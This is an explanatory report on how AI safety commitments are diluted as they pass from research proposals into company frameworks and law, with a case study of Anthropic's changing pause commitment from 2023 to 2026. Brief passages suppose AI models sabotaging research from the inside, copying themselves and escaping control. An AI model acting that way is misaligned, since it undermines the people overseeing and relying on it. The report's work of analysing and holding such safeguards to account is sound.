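# How AI safety commitments weaken as they pass from research into company policy and law

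## What a safety commitment is and what it means to dilute one

Some governments and the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published promises about how they will keep those systems from causing large-scale harm. The usual promises are to test a model for dangerous abilities, to guard it against theft, and to hold it back if the protections are not ready. Many began as proposals by researchers. Companies then rewrote the proposals as policy, and governments worked parts of them into pledges and laws. The wording changes at each step and often becomes weaker.

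Two invented clauses show how. Suppose a company publishes this:

> Before releasing any model, we will test whether it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If it can, we will hold the release until an outside auditor confirms our safeguards, and we will publish the auditor's report.

A year later the company replaces it with this:

> Before major releases, we intend to assess models for meaningful biological risk. Where appropriate, we may strengthen safeguards, drawing on internal and external expertise, and share relevant findings.

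Under the second version, the company could release a model that fails the original test, with no auditor and no published report, without breaking its commitment. Someone skimming could mistake this version for a tidier edit of the first, since both mention testing, safeguards, experts and reporting.

In this report, a safety commitment is a published statement in which a company or government binds itself to a safety practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) uses much the same definition to compare twelve pairs of successive company policies, commitment by commitment. The definition includes weak wording because otherwise a promise would stop counting as a commitment when "will" became "may", which is the kind of change this report examines. Zhu also counts plain statements of practice ("we red-team every model") as full-strength commitments, reasoning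 that the present tense in a policy document describes a standing practice.

### The parts of a company framework

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does when it finds them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

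The if-then commitment is at the core of most frameworks. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives its general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to add them. In his unusually exact example, the "if" is the ability to give a malicious person enough advice to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. His notes specify the person (college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, no relevant expertise) and the chance (above 10 percent, for instance). The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) only where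 terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

The "if" half is a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Thresholds in real frameworks tend to be looser than Karnofsky's. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR reproduces it, depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats.

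A pause commitment is a promise that, if a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards exist, the company will stop training or hold back release until they do. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic described its 2023 promise to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. Anthropic called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. That view is reasonable, because a company that promises safeguards but no pause hasn't said what it will do if the safeguards are late.

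Companies put some commitments in a companion document published alongside the framework, often to meet a legal duty. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy. Commitments can also move from the framework to a companion document. The May 2025 version of the policy set out plans for security audits, including a sampling-based audit of controls and independent testing by renowned experts. Zhu found the nearest surviving text in a companion document, where Anthropic describes its controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Someone who read only the framework would think the commitment had been deleted, when a weaker version remains in the companion document.

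### Who can change the text, and who can enforce it

A commitment may pass through four kinds of text, and who can amend or enforce the text depends on its kind.

A research paper binds nobody, so nobody can enforce it, and researchers can change their own papers whenever they like. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed the basic design of company frameworks. METR edited it a month later, after readers worried that it made voluntary policies look like a good substitute for regulation. METR rewrote the passage, explained the edit in a note and linked to the original version. Some companies have disclosed less when changing policies that have real consequences.

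A company can revise its own safety policy without anyone's consent. Anthropic accurately calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". Enforcement is also mostly internal, through boards, staff and any outside audits the company commissions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, a response to a US government request for comment, contrasts company policy with public policy, which a government can enforce.

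A negotiated pledge is harder to edit because no signatory controls the shared wording. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate", and the pledge created no body that could penalise a company for falling short. Each company can therefore weaken its commitment by loosening its own framework, without any change to the pledge.

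Only a legislature can amend a statute, and a public authority enforces it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, lets the Attorney General sue for up to $1 million per violation. A code of practice is less strict. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI binds only the companies that sign it, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees their compliance. Changes to the code go through the Commission's drafting process, so no signatory can revise it alone.

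Even when the law enforces a safety commitment, the company can still write and revise it. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need permission. The Attorney General therefore enforces the current version, so a company that dilutes its framework also reduces what the state can hold it to.

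### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Weaker" is too vague a word for comparing texts. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers three more specific measures, developed to describe what makes some international agreements more law-like than others. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds an actor, so that others may judge its conduct by legal standards. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the required conduct. Delegation is the extent to which third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules. Each can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests is binding and quite precise but gives almost no authority to any third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

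Company policies are not treaties, so obligation has a looser meaning here. It is how strongly a company has committed itself, whether or not a court would enforce the commitment. With that adjustment, the measures apply well to company policies.

One change that Zhu uses to calibrate the comparison weakens an obligation. A developer had written that its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning after attempts to break the safeguards. In the new version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

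A safety commitment can be diluted by making it less precise. The South Korean company Naver's 2024 framework set a goal of evaluating AI systems quarterly, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. In the 2026 version, Naver replaced the interval and the multiple with criteria about context, use case and impact. Under the old version, an outsider could have used a calendar and a benchmark to check whether an evaluation was due.

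The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy delegated judgment about safeguards to the company's own officers. The chief executive and a designated officer could approve interim measures in place of the required safeguards if they judged that the measures gave the same level of assurance. Under SB 53, by contrast, a public official can allege a violation and take the company to court.

The measures also interact. The Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a vague phrase that courts have spent more than a century defining. Where no court or similar body exists, Abbott and colleagues observe, the actors a vague rule is meant to govern usually end up interpreting it themselves. AI companies do this when they interpret their own frameworks. Anthropic's first policy set one threshold at a "substantial" increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse,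 and the Federation of American Scientists objected that nobody had defined "substantial". A judge might eventually have settled the word's meaning, but under a voluntary policy that decision falls to the company, which would have to pay for the safeguards the threshold triggers.

A more tightly worded commitment is not necessarily a better one. Abbott and colleagues do not treat more legalization as inherently superior, and they distinguish it from how demanding a rule is. A precise rule can constrain less than a vague one. For example, a driver who normally goes 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign reading "drive slowly" but has no need to for a limit of 55.

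### The ladder of verbs

Obligation usually shows in the main verb. Zhu sorts the verbs into four rungs, strongest first:

1. "must", "will", "commit to", and plain statements of present practice
2. "intend to", "aim to", "expect to"
3. "may", "could", "consider"
4. "recommend", "encourage"

A single policy can contain commitments from several rungs. In the row on known chemical and biological weapons in its 2026 policy, Anthropic writes that it "will maintain or improve" its existing protections. It then "expects" to keep meeting a stricter standard, though it cannot guarantee this. The next column recommends that stricter standard to the whole industry. The most demanding text in the row is also the least binding, which illustrates the separation between substance and legalization. The same policy requires Anthropic to publish a safety roadmap but describes the goals in it as "not hard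 commitments", which puts them below the bottom rung.

The third rung, "may", can express either a weak promise, as in "We may commission an audit", or a permission, as in "We may release the model without an audit if a rival has done so". A company can add such a permission without changing any "must" in the document, so counting verbs would not show that the commitment had weakened.

A commitment can weaken even when its verb stays the same. In 2025 Microsoft wrote that every six months "we will have an explicit discussion" of how to improve its framework. The 2026 version promises the discussion at least every twelve months, which halves the minimum frequency. In its change log, Microsoft attributes the new timing to regulatory obligations, and both California and the EU code call for a review at least once a year. Microsoft seems to have lowered a stronger voluntary promise to match the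 legal minimum.

### What counts as a material change

Zhu considered scoring verbs alone and rejected the idea, because most of the important edits lay elsewhere. The alternative was to call a change material if it alters at least one of six dimensions of a commitment. The invented revision at the start alters all of them:

| Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | any model | major releases |
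| Threshold or trigger | can guide a novice through making a biological weapon | "meaningful biological risk" |
| Actor | an outside auditor | "internal and external expertise" |
| Obligation strength | "will" | "intend to", "may" |
| Disclosure | publish the auditor's report | "share relevant findings" |
| Consequence | hold the release | "strengthen safeguards", where appropriate |

Renumbering sections, correcting typing errors and rewording a commitment without changing its strength do not count as material changes. If a company promises to test for risks "including" cyberattacks and biological weapons, Zhu treats the list as part of the promise, so dropping an item is material. If the list follows "for example", it only illustrates the promise, and removing it leaves the promise intact. When an edit strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, Zhu records it as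 a weakening, a convention that a more forgiving reader might dispute. SB 53 attaches duties to a "material modification" but does not define the phrase, so there is no official test.

### Dilution, breach, repeal and correction

Diluting a commitment means keeping it in the text but making it less specific, less binding or harder to enforce. Dilution is common, and about three-quarters of the material changes that Zhu traced to an earlier commitment weakened, removed or relocated it. Three other things resemble dilution, and each calls for a different response.

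A company breaches a commitment when the commitment still stands and the company does not do what it promised. If the invented company had released its model without the auditor while the first clause was in force, critics could have cited that clause against it. After the revision they could not, even if the company behaved in the same way. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition of legalization for a related reason, so that researchers can still ask whether more law-like rules produce more compliance. Showing a breach also requires facts about what happened inside a company, whereas anyone with both versions of a text can show dilution.

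Repeal means openly withdrawing a commitment. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy and publicly explained its reasons. The company had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Readers who reject that argument can still tell what ended and why. But the same revision dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and Zhu found no mention of that in Anthropic's account. Each commitment has to be labelled separately, because a single revision can contain both an open repeal and a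 quiet deletion. Openly weakening a commitment is still dilution, not repeal. Naver announced its new criteria in a press release, but the trigger is less precise than it was.

Correction is the hardest change to tell apart from dilution. A correction replaces a requirement that did not work with one that serves the same purpose at least as well. The people who designed these frameworks expected such changes. Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, warned that many current tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Naver's change might qualify as a correction, since a sixfold gain in general performance is a crude sign of danger and the context of use could be a better one. To decide, we would need evidence beyond the two texts that the old trigger worked badly, and some reason to think the new criteria would still catch the models they should.

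The hypothetical company could try the same defence. If its novice test kept flagging harmless models, that would justify a better test and might excuse the new threshold, but it would not explain why the auditor was gone.

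## What researchers proposed and what the first company frameworks adopted

Safety commitments began to weaken before any company revised its framework. In 2023 researchers proposed several practices that the first company policies either left out or adopted without the most demanding part. Four of these are easy to trace from the research to the policies: a stated limit on risk, safeguards specified in advance, outside audits and a duty to pause.

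### The proposals

Company staff helped write some of the proposals. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It recommended that developers run two kinds of test. Dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model could cause extreme harm, for example by exploiting software flaws or giving usable instructions for a weapon. Alignment evaluations check whether it would tend to use such abilities harmfully. If the results were bad enough, the paper said, the developer should delay a planned training run or pause one already under way. It also advised developers not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

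In the same month, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported a survey of experts on what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. Among them, 98 percent agreed that the companies should commission outside audits of powerful models before deploying them, and 92 percent that they should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Eighty-six percent agreed that the companies should publish their views on the risks, including how much risk they were willing to take. The 25 respondents who worked at the companies agreed with the survey's 50 statements more, on average, than the academics or the people at nonprofits and think tanks. Schuett and colleagues suspect that abstract wording raised the agreement. Respondents could favour a pause, for example, without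 saying what should trigger one.

METR, then called ARC Evals, turned these ideas into a template for company policy in September 2023. Under it, a developer would state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections it needed, how it would test for early warning signs, and whether it would pause if the protections fell short. It would also explain how others could verify that it was keeping these commitments.

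The template didn't specify how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) addressed that question. A capability threshold marks the point at which a company should add safeguards, but doesn't show that the remaining risk is tolerable. A risk threshold directly limits the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. The paper recommended that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk were still unreliable.

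*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) combines the elements of risk management into a single procedure, borrowing from aviation and nuclear power. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then picks measurable signals of danger, such as a model's score on certain tasks, and of how well its safeguards work. When a danger signal reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level.

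Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies in 2023, before the work on risk thresholds appeared, so we can't count its absence from those policies as a loss. But the survey had already found wide support for publishing an accepted level of risk, and most of the other companies wrote their frameworks after the Seoul pledge of May 2024.

### How twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the risk-management procedure, also used it to grade company frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) divided the procedure into 65 weighted criteria and scored twelve frameworks on each, from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Anthropic had the highest overall score at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, and Cohere had the lowest at 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied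 the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: which dangers a company looks for, how it decides what is too dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and who makes and checks the decisions.

| Area | Highest company score | Median | All best peer practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
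| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis and evaluation the weakest area because even the best practices combined score only 39 percent. Risk identification has a slightly lower median score. In that area, nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for previously unlisted kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10 percent. The median score was 6 percent for safeguards against losing control of an AI system and zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk.

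These percentages measure how fully a company wrote down the practices on SaferAI's list and how firmly it committed to them, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". They don't measure how safe a company is or how good its practices are. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if it set the threshold far too high. A company with careful internal procedures but a brief framework would score too low. A score can also be too high if a company does less than its framework promises. For example, xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing it.

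The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts other safety work, gave Meta 5 and DeepMind 20. Three of the people who designed SaferAI's procedure also worked on the grading, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed the G42 connection and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them for bias.

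The scores are also imperfect evidence about first frameworks because some of the graded texts were later versions. Naver's and Microsoft's were among the first versions, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had already revised theirs, so some of the gaps appeared only after revision. For instance, OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk, but OpenAI gets no credit for it because the later version lacks it. Where a practice is missing from all twelve texts, it is more likely that most companies never adopted it.

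### A stated risk tolerance

Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues also pair an outcome with a probability in their example for AI, but their limit is much looser, at most a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

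When Koessler and colleagues wrote in June 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks, all in their first versions. The companies had set capability thresholds but no clear limits on how likely and how severe a harm they would accept, so these limits were already missing when companies first turned the research into policy.

Some companies have since defined severe harm without saying what probability of it they would accept. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's definition was more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A company could accept a 1 percent or a 20 percent yearly chance of such a disaster and be consistent with either definition. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to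 a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance overall, with 22 percent.

The missing probability matters most when a company has a finished model and wants to release it. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to judge a risk acceptable after the fact, and that a limit set in advance makes this harder. They concede that the limit also creates a temptation to produce low risk estimates.

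### Safeguards specified in advance

Campos and colleagues propose a procedure that links a company's risk tolerance, the model's danger level and the required strength of the safeguards, so that fixing any two determines the third. If an unprotected model would carry a 10 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster and the company tolerates 1 percent, its safeguards must remove nine-tenths of the risk. If they can remove only half, the company has to keep the model less capable or admit that it has raised its tolerance. The company can do most of this work before the final training run, when it has less at stake.

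In 2023, METR had asked for something simpler, a statement of which protections each dangerous ability would require, much like Karnofsky's example of an if-then commitment.

Companies tended to specify the safeguards they already had but only vaguely describe the ones they would need next. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic listed detailed measures for its lower safety level, described the safeguards for the next level mostly by the results they should achieve, and set no such requirements for the level above that. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" without committing to them. No company set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

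The frameworks were stronger on security against theft. Amazon wrote nearly three pages about it and named its encryption standards, and Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to security levels published by the research organisation RAND. The best company score for security measures was 74 percent, compared with 40 percent for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the security teams could borrow from established practice. That seems right, since a company can cite an existing encryption standard, but nobody has written an equivalent standard for refusing to help with a weapon.

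On loss of control, companies mostly described research they intended to do. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models at its highest level of concern. That honestly describes the state of the field, but outsiders can't use it to judge whether the company will be ready.

### Outside audit

Shevlane and colleagues wanted independent auditors to examine models and judge whether they were safe to train or deploy. They suggested that in a mature system, a risky training run might need approval from an auditor or regulator. The survey statement with 98 percent support was also about auditing models before deployment.

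Companies made their firmest commitments to a different kind of audit. G42 promised annual external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic promised a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer can find that the company skipped a required test but has no mandate to find that the test was too easy. This kind of review is closer to an audit of a company's governance, which Schuett and colleagues listed separately. The experts were less enthusiastic about governance audits, though 86 percent still agreed with them.

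Some frameworks included outside testing of models and safeguards, usually with conditions. OpenAI would bring in third parties to test its safeguards if it thought this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". The first condition lets OpenAI decide whether outsiders test its safeguards. The second has some basis, since Shevlane and colleagues had themselves called the supply of auditors under-developed.

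Campos and colleagues also asked developers to promise not to suppress or interfere with outside evaluators' findings. All twelve companies scored zero on this.

### A duty to pause

The survey included the statement that companies should "pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from the companies averaged 1.36, while academics and people from civil society both averaged 1.91. The difference was not statistically significant with so few respondents, and even 1.36 indicates clear agreement.

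No company scored above 50 percent for its commitment to pause, and eight scored 25 percent or less. The four highest scorers each left a large gap. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at its highest capability level, but did not say whether it would withdraw models already in use. Anthropic promised to pause training, but used weaker language about deployment. Meta's duty applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its listed disasters, so it could cease to apply if another developer had a similar model. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it judged the risks "material and unjustifiable", which lets xAI decide both whether the risks meet that standard and how to respond.

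Researchers had put an exception in the original design. Under METR's template, a developer could continue scaling if it believed its rivals' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including advocating intensively for regulation. It then had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

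Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a looser exception. If a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government for regulation. METR had proposed that companies try such advocacy before using the exception, whereas Anthropic promised it after deciding to use the exception.

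### Was the science too young for numbers?

Defenders of the vaguer texts can reply that nobody knew enough in 2023 or 2024 to write better ones, and much of the research supports them. METR called the science of evaluating catastrophic risks "very new" and was unsure whether tests could catch early warnings without constant false alarms. Koessler and colleagues noted that data from past incidents was scarce and methods for modelling AI risks were underdeveloped. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists unsolved problems at each stage of risk management.

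The reply is most convincing for probabilities. An airline regulator can estimate the chance of a crash from past flights and crashes, but an AI company has no record of catastrophes to use. The reply also partly applies to safeguard targets. A company can measure how often people get round its filters, but it needs a model of how this leads to harm to know what rate is low enough.

Still, uncertainty about a risk estimate is a reason to use it cautiously, and Koessler and colleagues had already shown how. A company could publish a provisional risk limit and treat crossing it as grounds for telling the board or running more tests, without basing its decision on the estimate alone. Cohere treated immature science as a reason to do less, leaving self-replicating AI out of its framework partly because studies of it were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". When a risk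 is severe, poor evidence seems a better reason to keep monitoring it than to stop.

Some companies did set specific numbers. Besides the figures for deaths and damage, OpenAI set one threshold at a model that could produce a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic based its testing schedule on both elapsed time and growth in computing power, and received full marks for it. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on the same criterion, though a testing schedule requires no estimate of catastrophic risk.

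The reply is least convincing on governance, where the best practices combined scored 75 percent and the median company scored 20 percent. AI companies didn't have to invent risk committees and internal auditors, because banks and nuclear operators have long had them. A company can also promise to let an outside evaluator publish without waiting for progress in measurement.

A practice in one company's framework may be unrealistic for another. Companies outside the leading five wrote the best text on 16 of the 65 criteria, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these companies may have found it easier to make ambitious promises because they faced less pressure to carry them out. This is a reasonable concern about G42's annual audits. It applies less to Anthropic's testing schedule or to OpenAI's board committee, which reviews safety decisions that the full board can reverse, because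 both companies were building some of the most capable models in the world when they adopted these commitments.

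## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first in September 2023 and the latest in July 2026. All of them cover what the company will do if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if this happened, but it now promises to pause only in two situations that may never arise.

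### The promise of 2023

Anthropic originally promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures for the relevant AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level paired a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stricter protection against misuse and theft for more dangerous models, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon. If a new model showed ASL-3 abilities while Anthropic had only ASL-2 safeguards, Anthropic would have to hold it back.

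Anthropic also planned for the possibility that its testers had underestimated a model already on sale. It would "halt further deployment to new customers" and check existing uses for serious risks, according to a passage that a commenter quotes in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong forum discussion.

The promise had gaps from the start. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, because it struggled to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It therefore had no defined ASL-4 safeguards to wait for. Anthropic could also change the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who now works at the company, points out that Anthropic had always warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily think the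 company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

### Interim measures and looser tests

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it wrote in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that "we maintain our core commitment" not to train or deploy models without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels. The policy itself, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), opens with nearly the same promise.

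But if a safeguard was late, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could now approve interim measures instead. The LessWrong commenter objected that this permitted "more or less indefinite deployment" with substitutes, since Anthropic had not said what it would do if the specified safeguards proved too hard to build. A good substitute would protect people as well as the original, but the objection has some force because one of the two people judging the substitute was also responsible for the company's commercial success.

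Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, kept a stricter rule for training under the heading "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would not train models of equal or greater ability until that security was in place. Version 2.2, the last before the 2026 rewrite, still included this rule.

In version 2.0 Anthropic also loosened the tests that would show whether it needed to pause. The policy's changelog lists several of these changes. Anthropic extended the time allowed between comprehensive evaluations from three months to six. It dropped the requirement for a sixfold buffer in computing power between a tested model and the danger threshold. If a model could copy itself and survive on its own, this would now lead to more evaluation instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards.

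Anthropic had recently missed some of the old requirements. In a review of the policy's first year, it disclosed that its latest evaluations had finished three days late and that it hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal. It defended the longer interval by saying that the three-month cycle made teams test often instead of testing well. That is plausible, though Anthropic could also have avoided the delay by starting the evaluations three days earlier. SaferAI called the 2024 revision a step backwards because Anthropic had replaced specific requirements with more general ones.

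Anthropic had promised to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, which connected the pause to future models. It dropped that promise in version 2.1, in March 2025, and promised only to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic disclosed the change in the changelog, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. The summary on its website includes the new promise but not the old one.

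### The insider-theft edit of May 2025

ASL-3 included a security standard meant to prevent the theft of model weights. On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, Anthropic amended a footnote listing thieves the standard did not have to stop. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working under the influence of a government with advanced capabilities. The amended footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

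Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its security requirements at the last minute so that it could meet them. He pointed out that the company no longer had to be able to stop theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights.

Anthropic called the edit "a minor revision" on its website and gave its reasons in the changelog. The main danger behind ASL-3 was that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model to help them make weapons. Anthropic argued that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting trick that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model. ASL-3 security also applied to models that could automate some AI research. With those, the company mostly feared that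 a model would sabotage work from the inside, which does not require stealing it.

These reasons concern the threat rather than the difficulty of meeting the standard, and they may well be right. People do find mistakes in a standard when they have to apply it. But Anthropic could have made the same arguments in October 2024, when it last rewrote the standard. It doesn't explain in the changelog why it made the edit in the week before activation, or disclose whether it could have met the old version. If it could not, it would have had to find interim measures or hold back training. By narrowing the security standard, Anthropic reduced the number of situations in which it would have to pause, without changing the pause clause.

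### Version 3.0: pausing only from a position of strength

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 3.0 (2026), the promises to delay are in an appendix about competitors.

One promise applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The other promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Under the same appendix, if a competitor adopts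 a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Neither promise applies if a rival with poor safeguards is a few months behind, because Anthropic then has no significant lead and its competitors are not all safe. Version 3.0 therefore removed the duty to pause in a situation much like the one its introduction describes, in which other companies continue without strong protections. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but looked "likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

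Uncertainty also allows Anthropic to continue. The first promise applies only if the company has clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, and it acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had to pause unless an exception applied. Version 3.0 still uses the verb "will", but under it the company can continue unless it can establish one of two facts about its competitors.

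The definition of "highly capable" narrows the duty further. In version 3.0 the term meant, for the time being, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A model that helped people make biological weapons would not meet this definition, so neither promise to delay would cover it. Anthropic's separate promise about its existing protections covers those weapons.

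Anthropic moved its more demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. If a model could help expert teams create new kinds of biological weapon, for example, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the model won't make attacks with such weapons significantly more likely. It expects this to require roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to share what it learns about the threat with policymakers.

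### What version 3.0 added

Anthropic also required itself to publish Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models with safeguards in place, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving those safeguards. An outside organisation must review some Risk Reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, gained a say in some decisions.

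| Addition | What Anthropic has to do | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | Publish one every three to six months, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it | Whether to stop if the risk is high, and what to redact |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Publish goals and report whether it met them | What the goals are and when to change them |
| External review | Obtain one if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions | Whether those conditions hold, and whether to seek review in other cases |
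| Board and trust approval | Obtain both if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' AI already poses | All other decisions, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make |

Anthropic has committed to explaining its decisions more fully than before, but not to making any particular decision. If it concluded in a Risk Report that a model posed a high risk, it would have to publish that conclusion and its reasons for continuing.

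Anthropic promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its rivals' models are just as risky. A company that has to publish such an acknowledgement may reconsider the decision behind it. Outside review has also produced public disagreement. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the February report's section on automated research. In the second, it anticipated changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the report. METR returned to the subject in November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

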